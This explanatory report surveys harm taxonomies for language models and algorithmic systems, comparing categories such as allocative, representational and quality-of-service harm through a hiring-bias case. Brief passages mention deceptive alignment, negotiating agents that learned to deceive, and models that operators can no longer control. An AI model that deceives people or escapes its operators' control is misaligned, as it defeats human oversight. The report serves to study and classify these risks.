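# Taxonomies of harm from language models and the earlier categories of algorithmic harm

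## What is a harm taxonomy, and what does it sort?

A harm taxonomy classifies the ways a technology can injure people or deprive them of something they value. Dozens exist for artificial intelligence, and the online list *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* includes 26 of them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) still update *The AI Risk Repository*, a database that now lists 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Since about 2017, computing researchers have mostly sorted harms by what people lose, and the usual headings are representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and societal harm. The companies that build the most capable language models sort much of their testing by what a model can do, such as help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network.

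A language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and then generates, translates or summarises text. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model, before or after release, which may cover its abilities, weaknesses or effects on the world. Developers report many of their evaluations in a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for its most capable models. It lists the severe risks the developer tests for and commits the developer to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

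### Harm, hazard, hazardous event and risk

Safety engineers had defined harm, hazard and risk well before anyone applied these terms to language models. *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, for people who write safety standards for any kind of product. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

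Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants, and the model gives lower rankings to people whose names are common in one racial group. The bias is a hazard, but it hurts nobody until the model is used. The hazardous event occurs when a recruiter runs real applications through the model. The harm is that a qualified person doesn't get an interview. Stating the risk requires saying how often that happens and how badly it affects the applicant.

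Read strictly, though, Guide 51 excludes this harm, because a lost interview does not damage health, property or the environment. Computing researchers use a wider definition. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues' *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, defines harms as the "adverse lived experiences" that follow from a system's operation in the world. Some governance bodies have widened the term too. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) counts infringement of rights among the consequences that make an event an AI incident, alongside physical injury, property loss and disruption to critical infrastructure. The narrow sense would exclude half of the older categories from a comparison of taxonomies, so harm here means any loss or injury that a person, a group, an institution or the environment actually suffers.

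The engineers' scheme can accommodate a biased model with little change. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives an example in which the hazard is a language model that produces text biased for or against particular groups. Khlaaf rates the severity "critical", because discrimination may lead to physical or mental injury or to consequential errors about many people, and puts the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten. The likelihood figures illustrate the method and are not measurements.

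Khlaaf also criticizes AI researchers for using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and the criticism still applies. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which combines two terms that Guide 51 separates, "hazard" and "hazardous event".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases for frontier AI, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It suggests that Guide 51's hazardous event appears to correspond to what AI safety researchers call a "threat model", roughly an account of how a frontier model could end up causing serious harm. This mapping is useful for reading developers' documents, but a little loose. Khlaaf points out that threat modelling in computer security protects a system from its surroundings,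 whereas a safety assessment protects the surroundings from the system. Frontier developers have borrowed the security term for what is largely the safety task. The paper also classes as hazardous events both "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both are standing properties of a model, and so closer to hazards. The event would be somebody using the capability, or the model acting on the hidden aim.

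### One rejected applicant, four labels

A taxonomy can sort harms by the loss people suffer, the cause, the intent of whoever acted, or the capability of the model. The hiring case gets a different label under each, and there is enough evidence on it to check the labels against.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, said yes to only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black-named applicant in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points across 24,024 pairs, somewhat more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among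 human recruiters at 108 large American firms. Every model released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-named applicants. The researchers suspect that changes in post-training, the stage at which developers adjust a model's behaviour, explain the reversal. That may well be right, but the study tested only one model from 2023. Another audit, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), compared résumés with names against the same résumés without them. The direction again varied by model, with some scoring the named versions lower and others higher.

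Someone who sorts harms by loss starts with what the applicant lost. Shelby and colleagues would file the case under allocative harm, in its subcategory "opportunity loss". They give a nearly identical example, in which systems that match employers with candidates put men's résumés first.

Some taxonomies sort harms by what went wrong. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, listed in *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, divides failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. If the developer trained a hiring model on skewed records, that is an engineering failure. If the model was never fit for hiring and the vendor claimed it was, that is a failure of communication. Slattery and colleagues instead record whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose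 before or after deployment. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Yampolskiy proposed the same three axes in 2016. The hiring case is hard to place on the first axis, because the model ranked the applicants but a recruiter acted on the ranking. Slattery and colleagues put such interactions, along with risks whose source is unclear, in an "other" class, which contains 21% of the risks they coded.

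**Intent.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and distinguishes the first two largely by intent. When the model marks down a group without anyone intending it, the case is a malfunction. It would be malicious use if the recruiter had instructed the model to do so, though the applicant would lose the same interview. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment and are not defined by intent, so the division doesn't rest on intent alone. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, reports that debate about open AI models focused on people with bad intentions and often overlooked the harm caused by well-meaning developers and ill-judged deployments.

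**Capability.** *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, another entry in the online list, names nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. Reading résumés is not among them. It would fall under something like "document screening", and a developer would have little reason to set a threshold for that. A more basic problem is that racial bias in screening does not seem to grow with ability. Gao and colleagues found the widest racial gap in a small Meta model, and no significant gap in a larger Meta model released four months later. Two models prove little, but they don't support the idea that a capability score would identify the worse screener.

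These labels are compatible, but mixing them in one list causes confusion. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), designed for audits, uses unfair treatment as an example. Worse outcomes for a protected group are the risk, an inaccessible interface is a mechanism through which the risk surfaces, and unrepresentative training data is a cause. It criticizes most taxonomies for putting all three on one level. A count of the categories in such a taxonomy combines risks, mechanisms and causes.

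### A test of fit

In the later sections, a newer harm fits an older category if the category names the loss, who bears it, and how the system causes it. This test is the report's own, and none of the works cited here proposes it.

Sorting harms by loss alone would make the categories too broad. "Economic loss" covers both the wages a rejected job applicant never earns and the ransom a hospital pays after a cyberattack, yet preparing for one would not prepare a team for the other. The harms arise differently because the hiring system sorts people and an employer acts on the result, whereas in the hospital case the system has helped an attacker.

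The bearer of a harm needs to be named because some older categories apply only to particular bearers. Shelby and colleagues describe allocative harm as the withholding of information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups. Read literally, that covers the Black-named applicants whom GPT-3.5-turbo rejected but not the White-named applicants whom later models rejected, although both groups suffered the same loss in the same way. Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as a failure of equal treatment. If allocative harm is defined more broadly, as unfairly withholding resources or opportunities from members of a group, both cases pass all three parts of the test.

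This standard is demanding and requires judgement. Shelby and colleagues allow for grey areas between their categories and for several harms in a single case. If the loss alone decided whether a harm fits a category, more harms would fit, but the categories would give testers less guidance on where to look.

### What taxonomies are for

A taxonomy's first use is to help people anticipate harms. A product team that asks what could go wrong is limited to what its members think of, and a list compiled from other people's experience widens the search. Auditors and evaluators then turn the entries into tests. The distinction between a risk and its mechanisms helps here, because they cannot test for "discrimination" as such but can measure a gap in interview rates between matched applicants.

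People who record incidents also need categories, first of all to separate actual harm from potential harm. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. The biased ranking model would be a hazard until an employer used it to reject someone, which would be an incident. An incident register that used Guide 51's narrow definition of harm would not record the rejection.

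Lawmakers sort AI systems into categories that carry legal duties. The European Union's AI Act treats recruitment systems as high risk and requires assessments and continued monitoring, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Gao and colleagues recount that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Hiring discrimination can therefore have serious legal consequences even when a list of dangerous capabilities omits it.

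Frameworks can use the same word for different things. Slattery and colleagues observe that "privacy" refers in one framework to a model leaking sensitive details from its training data, and in another to freedom from government surveillance. Two companies could therefore both report that they had tested for privacy without having run any of the same tests.

Harms that a taxonomy leaves out tend to go untested, because evaluators build tests from its categories. An untested harm has no result to report in the system card, so nothing in the record prompts anyone to add it later. Shelby and colleagues concede that their own taxonomy could divert attention from other harms in this way. Some subjects appear in few taxonomies to begin with. Among the frameworks in the repository, 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. The *International AI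 Safety Report 2026* has no section on discrimination among its chapters on risk because its chosen scope is risks at the frontier of capability, and it leaves broader social impacts to others. Still, an evaluator who used its contents page as a checklist would have no heading for the rejected applicant except reliability.

Including a harm in a taxonomy also doesn't guarantee that anyone tests for it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting on privacy, labour and the environment scored close to zero, even though privacy is part of one of the seven main domains in the repository. Interviewees' explanations included a shortage of meaningful evaluations for most social impacts, too few researchers to carry them out, and some reluctance among developers to draw attention to risks.

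## How did computing research classify harms from algorithmic systems?

Most classifications that sort harms by what people lose build on a distinction that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities, as in the hiring case. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it, even if nobody loses a job or a loan as a result.

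Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction to a larger audience the same year in "The Trouble with Bias", a keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. The conference, a leading meeting for machine learning, drew nearly 8,000 researchers to Long Beach, California, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*.

According to Gizmodo Australia's account of Crawford's talk, "bias" in machine learning usually means an estimation error, or a sample with too many or too few people of some kind. Crawford was concerned with a system's unequal effects on different groups. In Packt Hub's summary of her argument, allocation happens at a definite moment, so a researcher can easily record who got a mortgage and who didn't. Representation affects attitudes and beliefs slowly, and is harder to formalise and track.

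In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for first names associated with Black people brought up ads containing the word "arrest" more often than searches for names associated with white people. A study that counts only unequal decisions will miss this harm, because nobody had applied for anything and so there was no decision to audit.

Crawford also held that representational harm is at the root of allocative harm. This gives engineers a practical reason to care about representational harm, but it could also lead them to treat a demeaning portrayal as important only when it affects hiring or lending. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and found a good deal of this. Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motivation, but only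 four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Stereotyping motivated 50 papers, and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. In language research, at least, allocative harm had become the neglected kind. Researchers mostly measured representation, and 16% of the papers cited a more distant allocative harm alongside it. For stereotyping, this was usually an effect on résumé screening, which many researchers imagined but did not measure.

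The word "bias" hid such mismatches. Blodgett and colleagues list three quite different findings that researchers had all called racial bias:

- Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words, placed names associated with African Americans closer to unpleasant words.
- Sentiment analysis software scored sentences differently depending on whose names they contained.
- Toxicity detectors rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive.

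The toxicity detectors disadvantage the people who write the tweets, whereas the other two findings concern people whom others write about. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also argued that representational harms are harmful in their own right, because language helps keep social hierarchies in place. Beliefs about a way of speaking tend to become beliefs about the people who speak that way.

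### Systems that work worse for some people

A "quality-of-service harm" occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others, even if it doesn't deny anyone anything or portray anyone badly. Shelby and colleagues credit the term to Bird and colleagues, who described Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit for checking models for unfairness, in 2020. Speech recognition is the usual example. In research that Shelby and colleagues cite, transcription systems made roughly 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. When the software gets their words wrong, people have to correct the errors or change how they talk.

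Blodgett and colleagues classed differences in performance as representational harms. A separate category seems more useful because the remedies differ. More recordings of a dialect may narrow a gap in speech recognition error rates, but they won't fix an insulting advertisement. The categories can still overlap when someone uses the software for something important. If an employer uses it to transcribe video job applications, a speaker can lose the job because of a poor transcript, which is an allocative harm.

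The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, drew up a parallel scheme in 2017 that focuses more on legal injury. A chart in FPF's *Unfairness By Algorithm* groups the harms of automated decisions under loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment and loss of liberty, and marks each harm as individual or collective, and as illegal or simply unfair. A second chart groups harms that might respond to the same remedy. The computing researchers' categories do not separate illegal harms from unfair ones, and they give loss of liberty much less prominence. Shelby and colleagues, for example, mention wrongful arrest as one of many items in a sub-type of societal harm.

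Other researchers classified the causes of harm rather than the resulting losses. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) identifies seven points at which harm can enter a machine learning system, from data collection to deployment. The framework helps engineers find what to fix once someone has decided which outcomes count as harmful.

### Five categories from 172 sources

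Shelby and colleagues wanted to gather this scattered work into one vocabulary that a product team with little knowledge of harms could use. In February 2022 they began searching the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, an index of computing research, for eight terms. Five combined "harm" with "algorithmic", "sociotechnical", "AI", "ML" (for machine learning) or "data". The other three were "harm(s) taxonomy" and the names of the two categories from 2017. The search returned 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. They found another 125 sources by following citations and searching the publications of non-governmental and professional organisations. They excluded 38 sources that failed their criteria or had no full text available, which left 172.

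Two researchers independently read the sources and gave each new kind of harm a code, a short label to reuse whenever the same harm came up. They stopped looking for papers once further reading produced no new themes, and completed the coding in July 2022. About 80% of the articles described more than one type of harm. The team then clustered the codes, generally naming a cluster after its most frequently cited term, and went through the process three times.

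The final taxonomy has five categories and 20 sub-types. Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm keep roughly their earlier meanings. Interpersonal harm occurs when a system damages relations between people or communities, or diminishes a person's sense of self and agency. Societal harm covers large-scale effects, which people often feel indirectly and cannot trace to a single incident. The examples below come from sources Shelby and colleagues reviewed, a few of them from Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language model risks.

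| Category | Sub-type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Stereotyping social groups | A language model refers to women doctors as if "doctor" meant a man |
| | Demeaning social groups | Searches for Black-identifying names bring up more advertisements about arrests |
| | Erasing social groups | A search for "lesbian wedding" returns pictures of straight weddings |
| | Alienating social groups | Image search results leave out people like the user, who concludes that they don't belong |
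| | Denying people the opportunity to self-identify | A classifier with only two genders assigns one to a non-binary person |
| | Reifying essentialist social categories | Software infers gender by comparing a face with a template |
| Allocative | Opportunity loss | A system wrongly denies people of colour welfare benefits, mortgages or kidney transplants |
| | Economic loss | A language model capitalises on artists' ideas and makes their work less profitable |
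| Quality-of-service | Alienation | A speaker feels excluded by voice software that cannot follow their dialect |
| | Increased labour | A speaker changes how they talk to get a clear response |
| | Service or benefit loss | Voice software reverses the meaning of a message and wastes somebody's time |
| Interpersonal | Loss of agency or control | A photo app shows a person at work a picture of their dead mother |
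| | Technology-facilitated violence | A woman's former partner appears to follow her and interfere with her car through its app |
| | Diminished health and well-being | Apps keep showing maternity advertisements to a woman who has miscarried |
| | Privacy violations | A shop's analytics infer a daughter's pregnancy before her father knows of it |
| Societal | Information harms | Users cannot tell how an algorithm selects what they see |
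| | Cultural harms | An image search for "thug" returns mostly Black men |
| | Political and civic harms | Bots simulate mass agreement and sway votes |
| | Macro socio-economic harms | Companies exploit workers in the supply chains behind AI |
| | Environmental harms | Training and running models uses energy and water, and discarded servers become waste |

### Where the boundaries are loose

The first round of coding produced 14 representational codes, 11 allocative, 10 quality-of-service, 66 interpersonal and 68 societal. The last two categories made up 134 of the 169 codes, or 79%, and Shelby and colleagues condensed those 134 into nine sub-types. Some of the difference arose because researchers had largely agreed on terms for the first three categories, while the other two took shape only as the team sorted its material. The interpersonal and societal categories may also be larger because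 they are loosely bounded and take in anything that affects a person's life or society at large but doesn't fit the established headings. The counts measure how many ways researchers described a harm, not how often it happens or how bad it is.

Shelby and colleagues' interpersonal category is broad enough to include physical injury. They place it under diminished health and well-being, along with emotional distress, misgendering and damage to reputation, and mention collisions as an example of a safety failure. But when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, it is hard to see which relation between people the system has damaged. Injury is part of one of the taxonomy's 20 sub-types, whereas Guide 51, written by safety engineers, puts it first in its definition of harm.

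Two other severe harms get even less room. Use as "weapons of war" appears in a list of political and civic harms, between the erosion of human rights and surveillance that targets people of colour. That sub-type starts from the idea of people losing political influence, which poorly describes what a weapon does to its victims. Shelby and colleagues put flash crashes, sudden market falls caused by automated trading, under macro socio-economic harms. This placement is easier to defend because a crash damages an economy, but the rest of the sub-type concerns inequality and working conditions, so a reader would learn little from it about how a trading system fails.

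Some cases could fit more than one category. Shelby and colleagues classify a search for "thug" that returns mostly Black men as cultural harm, but a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returns mostly Black women as stereotyping, although both present a Black group as typical of something undesirable. They classify the first by its damage to a whole community and the second by what the results imply about a group. Alienation also appears twice, once as the loss of dignity and belonging that a portrayal causes and once as the frustration of using a product that fails. These overlaps matter little for brainstorming, but they make the categories unreliable for counting, because two careful people could classify the same case differently.

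### Is a representational harm an output or an effect?

Researchers still disagree about what belongs in the representational category, although it looks like the best defined of the five. Shelby and colleagues took most of its sub-types from Katzman and colleagues, who study image tagging, the use of software to attach descriptive labels to pictures. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Katzman and colleagues identify four types of representational harm, while Shelby and colleagues list six. Katzman and colleagues also divide existing ways of measuring "fairness" in image tagging into five approaches. They find that researchers can use each approach to measure all four types, so a researcher's choice of metric doesn't reveal which harm they are trying to measure.

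Part of the disagreement is over denying people the opportunity to self-identify. Shelby and colleagues count this as a representational harm, but according to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025), Katzman and colleagues regard it as something that can lead to one. Corvi and colleagues trace many such disputes to the use of "harm" to mean what a system does, the effect on people, or the wider consequences for society. They name Shelby and colleagues among the works whose usage varies in this way.

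Chien and Danks (2024) had already objected to defining representational harm by a system's behaviour alone. As Corvi and colleagues summarise the argument, the harm is a portrayal's negative effect on people's psychological states. Chien and Danks divide these effects into changes in how people understand identity, stress from a sense of danger or lack of control, and changes in how people feel about their own identities and relationships. On this view, a stereotyped sentence that a model generates in a laboratory has not yet harmed anyone, and removing such sentences may not address what distresses people.

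Corvi and colleagues try to keep both parts by borrowing from speech act theory, the philosopher J. L. Austin's 1962 account of how people do things by speaking. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the words and their order are the locutionary act, making a request is the illocutionary act, and the salt arriving is a perlocutionary effect, a consequence in the world. When a language model generates the claim that gay men are not very masculine, the illocutionary act is stereotyping. The representational harm is the perlocutionary effect, which they define as the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy.

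Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as kinds of behaviour and divide them into 36 finer patterns, such as denying that a group exists or likening its members to animals. An annotator can look for these patterns in a model's output without first deciding whether anyone was hurt. Corvi and colleagues also re-sort earlier lists of harms by separating behaviours from effects. Blodgett's 2021 taxonomy, for example, had listed reduced participation in public debate alongside stereotyping. They reclassify it as an effect, which researchers would have to study in people over time because inspecting outputs could not reveal it.

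This distinction is an improvement for anyone who designs a test, and it resembles the one safety engineers draw between a hazardous event and the harm that follows. Its weakness is that Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment takes place when the system generates the output. If every stereotyping sentence entrenches a hierarchy at that moment, the effect follows from the behaviour by definition, and there is nothing further to measure. The distinction matters mainly for what they call second-order effects, such as changes in belief after somebody has read the text, which are close to what Chien and Danks wanted researchers to study. If harm is defined as a loss that somebody suffers, entrenchment by a sentence that nobody reads would not qualify.

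Corvi and colleagues acknowledge another gap: their account covers individual outputs but not the distribution of outputs. In 2015, according to Gizmodo, Google's image search returned almost only men for terms such as "CEO". The stereotype lies in the proportion of men rather than in any single photograph, so an annotator who checked the pictures one at a time against the 36 patterns would flag none of them.

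### The taxonomy applied to disability

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) tested Shelby and colleagues' five categories in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*. They reviewed 76 publications from 2019 to 2023, labelled 175 instances of harm with the categories' sub-types, and grouped the instances into 48 patterns. Every sub-type had examples except environmental harm. They expect the climate effects of training AI systems to fall disproportionately on disabled people, but they found no source that described a direct case.

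A wheelchair user reported that the face recognition on a Windows computer recognised their cat but not them. Proctoring software for remote exams can flag uncontrolled eye movements as suspicious, which puts some disabled students at risk of losing a qualification. Deaf and hard-of-hearing people told researchers that wrong punctuation in captions hinders them more than wrong spelling. Word error rate, the measure used to compare Black and white speakers, does not capture that problem, so a captioning system could score well and still serve these viewers badly.

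Because Wang and colleagues began with the taxonomy and looked for instances of it, their finding nearly every sub-type is only modest evidence that it is complete. The three patterns they had to add are more informative:

- **Unverifiable output.** A blind person who relies on software to describe a picture often has no independent way to check the description.
- **Rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology.** An institution can replace human interpreters with cheap automatic translation into sign language, and so appear to provide access while the service gets worse.
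- **Legitimising the medical model of disability.** Systems that detect or aim to eliminate disability treat it as a defect in the person, and disregard the part that surroundings play.

Wang and colleagues classify the first of these as a quality-of-service harm in their introduction and as an interpersonal harm in their results. Both labels are defensible, since the product serves blind users worse and also makes them dependent on it. The team also merged increased labour with service loss, because the two usually occurred together in their material. The sources seldom contained explicit categories, so the labelling relied on interpretation. The team chose not to seek agreement among its annotators because it considered conflicting readings valuable. As a result, nobody knows how consistently a second team would apply the same labels.

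Interpersonal harm was the largest category, with 61 instances, and allocative harm made up only 10%. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these shares as a measure of how common each harm is in the world. They chose venues that publish studies of people using technology, and such studies detect frustration with a product more easily than an unfair benefits decision. They add that quantitative fairness researchers tend to study representational and quality-of-service harms, which are easier to test, and have difficulty studying harms that depend on who holds power over whom.

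### What the search could find

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and leave out the work of community advocates, who may describe harms differently. They warn against treating the taxonomy as final or using it alone to quantify how harmful a system is. They also finished coding their sources four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those sources covered language models and image generators, but researchers then had little experience of hundreds of millions of people talking to a language model every week.

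The choice of search terms also subtly favored sources that already used two of the categories. Two of the eight terms were "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which Shelby and colleagues included because these ideas had dominated the machine learning literature since 2017. They then reported strong agreement on both categories. The agreement is probably real, since 125 of the 210 sources they considered came from citations and targeted searches. But following citations starts from papers already found, and searching for a term finds people who use it.

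All eight terms contain the word "harm", so the keyword search favoured work on harm over work on risk, safety, misuse or accidents. Shelby and colleagues knew of some of that other work, and their background section cites a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI and a taxonomy of the harms of cyberattacks as examples of schemes for a particular domain. But none of their search terms would have led them directly to research on whether a model could act against its operators' instructions or help someone build a weapon.

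## What did the first taxonomies of language model harms keep, add and leave out?

In December 2021 a team at DeepMind, an AI laboratory that belongs to Google's parent company, published a taxonomy for language models alone. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas. A shorter version, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues' *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022), appeared the following June at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The six areas, under their 2021 names, are:

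- **Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity.** The model reproduces unjust or abusive language from its training data, or works worse for some groups.
- **Information hazards.** The model leaks or works out true information that is private or sensitive.
- **Misinformation harms.** The model generates false or misleading statements, and people believe them.
- **Malicious uses.** Somebody deliberately uses the model to cause harm.
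- **Human-computer interaction harms.** People trust the model too much, or treat it as human, because it converses.
- **Automation, access and environmental harms.** Widespread use costs jobs, energy and water, and benefits some groups more than others.

The older terms appear mainly in the first area of the taxonomy, where Weidinger and colleagues mention the distinction between allocative and representational harm. One of their examples there is software that reads CVs and passes over applicants from groups that have historically faced discrimination. The taxonomy covers this harm under one of its 21 risks.

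The areas differ mostly in how a harm comes about, and less in what people lose. A loss of privacy can fall under three of them. It is an information hazard if the model repeats somebody's address from its training data, a malicious use if a government searches private messages for dissent, and an interaction harm if a chatbot gets a lonely user to reveal a secret. Weidinger and colleagues sorted harms this way because the origin of a harm often suggests a remedy. A leaked secret and a correct guess feel much the same to the person concerned, but they need different remedies. A developer can prevent many leaks by removing private data before training, but a model can still guess someone's religion from data about other people, so the developer also has to restrict what the model infers.

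### Observed and anticipated risks

Weidinger and colleagues marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". The 2021 version listed 11 observed risks and 10 anticipated ones, which included all four malicious uses. Often researchers had observed only a model's behaviour, not an injury. When a group of medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3 whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, it replied "I think you should". No real patient was involved, so this was a hazard in Guide 51's terms. In another case, the chatbot Lee Luda disclosed real names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class action against its maker.

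The marks also changed between versions, so they are best read as one team's judgement at the time. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed in 2022, though much of the evidence was the same, such as a student's GPT-3 blog post that had reached the top of the Hacker News website in 2020. Unequal access to language models went from observed to anticipated. The 2022 version still gives the total number of risks as 21, but it has only 20 headings, because the team merged some risks and split another.

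### What the taxonomy added

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Most of the older categories concern systems that misjudge, misrepresent or fail people, whereas here a model causes harm by giving accurate information. For example, it might reveal a trade secret, or tell someone about a grave illness with no doctor there to help. Weidinger and colleagues also point out that the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, included online discussions of unfixed security flaws, which a model might pass on to an attacker.

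Misinformation, in the 2022 wording, is false or poor-quality output "without malicious intent of the user". Language models produce it because they learn which sequences of words are likely, and a likely sentence can be false. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat", so training only on true sentences would not solve the problem. Weidinger and colleagues also argue, without measuring it, that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on the more accurate model. If so, improving a model's accuracy doesn't guarantee less harm.

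Malicious use is hard to recognise because the user's intent defines it. A satirist and a swindler could both request an email in the voice of a famous journalist, and the model might write the same email for both. An evaluator who sees only the text cannot tell who requested it. Weidinger and colleagues concede that finding out the user's intent may be impractical or may invade the user's privacy. The category also does not specify what the victim loses, which could be money in a case of fraud or freedom in the case of a dissident under surveillance.

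The fifth area deals with conversation. People respond socially to a human-like chatbot even when they know it is a machine, and in one study they disclosed more private information to it than to a machine-like one. They may also confide in a chatbot because they don't fear its judgement. Weidinger and colleagues discuss how users might be manipulated, and cite an experiment in which two software agents trained to negotiate with each other learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. A safety researcher would be at least as interested in the agents' own tendencies, but the taxonomy has no heading for these.

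### Cyberattacks, weapons and the limits of scope

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed "assisting code generation for cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use" as one of four malicious uses of language models. Their invented example is a request for a trojan, a program that hides malicious code, to attack the authority that runs the Panama Canal. As evidence, they cite the developers of a coding tool based on GPT-3, who had suggested that such tools might make it cheaper to write malware that changes its features to escape detection. "Weapons" here meant code for autonomous weapon systems, and the entry does not mention biological or chemical weapons. The 2022 version narrowed the heading to cyber security threats, although "weaponisation" remains in its summary table.

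The 2021 version leaves out risks that depend on superintelligence or on capabilities "several years in the future", and refers readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety. As a result, no entry covers a model that its operators can no longer control. The team worked from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, when people still had to correct most model-written code before it would run smoothly. The limit was reasonable for a document meant to guide what developers should fix next. The 2022 version covers only risks in the best models of the day, but acknowledges that many of them intersect with longer-term concerns. By 2026 the "several years" have largely passed, so anyone who still uses the taxonomy as a checklist will omit risks that were too distant to include in 2021.

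### How the 21 risks fit the five categories

The table below compares the 2021 risks with the five categories of Shelby and colleagues, using the test of loss, bearer and cause. A risk is a "clean" fit if one category describes it well, "splits" if its losses belong in different categories, and "resists" if no category describes it well. Shelby and colleagues themselves placed at least two of these risks, exclusionary norms and creative work, but the other placements are open to argument.

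| Risk in Weidinger and colleagues (2021) | Mark | Place among the five categories | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Observed | Representational; allocative where someone acts on the output | Splits |
| Exclusionary norms | Observed | Representational | Clean |
| Toxic language | Observed | Representational if it demeans a group; interpersonal if it distresses a reader | Splits |
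| Lower performance for some languages and groups | Observed | Quality-of-service | Clean |
| Leaking private information | Observed | Interpersonal (privacy) | Clean |
| Correctly inferring private information | Anticipated | Interpersonal (privacy) | Clean |
| Leaking or inferring sensitive information | Anticipated | None for a company's or a state's secrets | Resists |
| False or misleading information | Observed | Interpersonal for the person deceived; societal for public trust | Splits |
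| Material harm from poor information, as in medicine or law | Observed | Interpersonal for an injury; allocative, loosely, for lost money | Splits |
| Leading users to unethical or illegal actions | Observed | Depends on what the user does | Resists |
| Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Anticipated | Societal (information, political and civic) | Clean |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Anticipated | Interpersonal for the deception; none for the theft | Resists |
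| Code for cyberattacks, weapons or malicious use | Anticipated | Depends on the target | Resists |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Anticipated | Interpersonal (privacy); societal (political and civic) | Splits |
| Overreliance on a human-like system | Anticipated | Interpersonal (agency, health) | Clean |
| Exploiting users' trust | Anticipated | Interpersonal (privacy, agency) | Clean |
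| Stereotypes in an assistant's persona | Observed | Representational | Clean |
| Environmental harms from operating models | Observed | Societal (environmental) | Clean |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Anticipated | Societal (macro socio-economic) | Clean |
| Undermining creative economies | Anticipated | Allocative for the artist; societal for the industry | Splits |
| Unequal access to benefits | Observed | Allocative; societal (macro socio-economic) | Splits |

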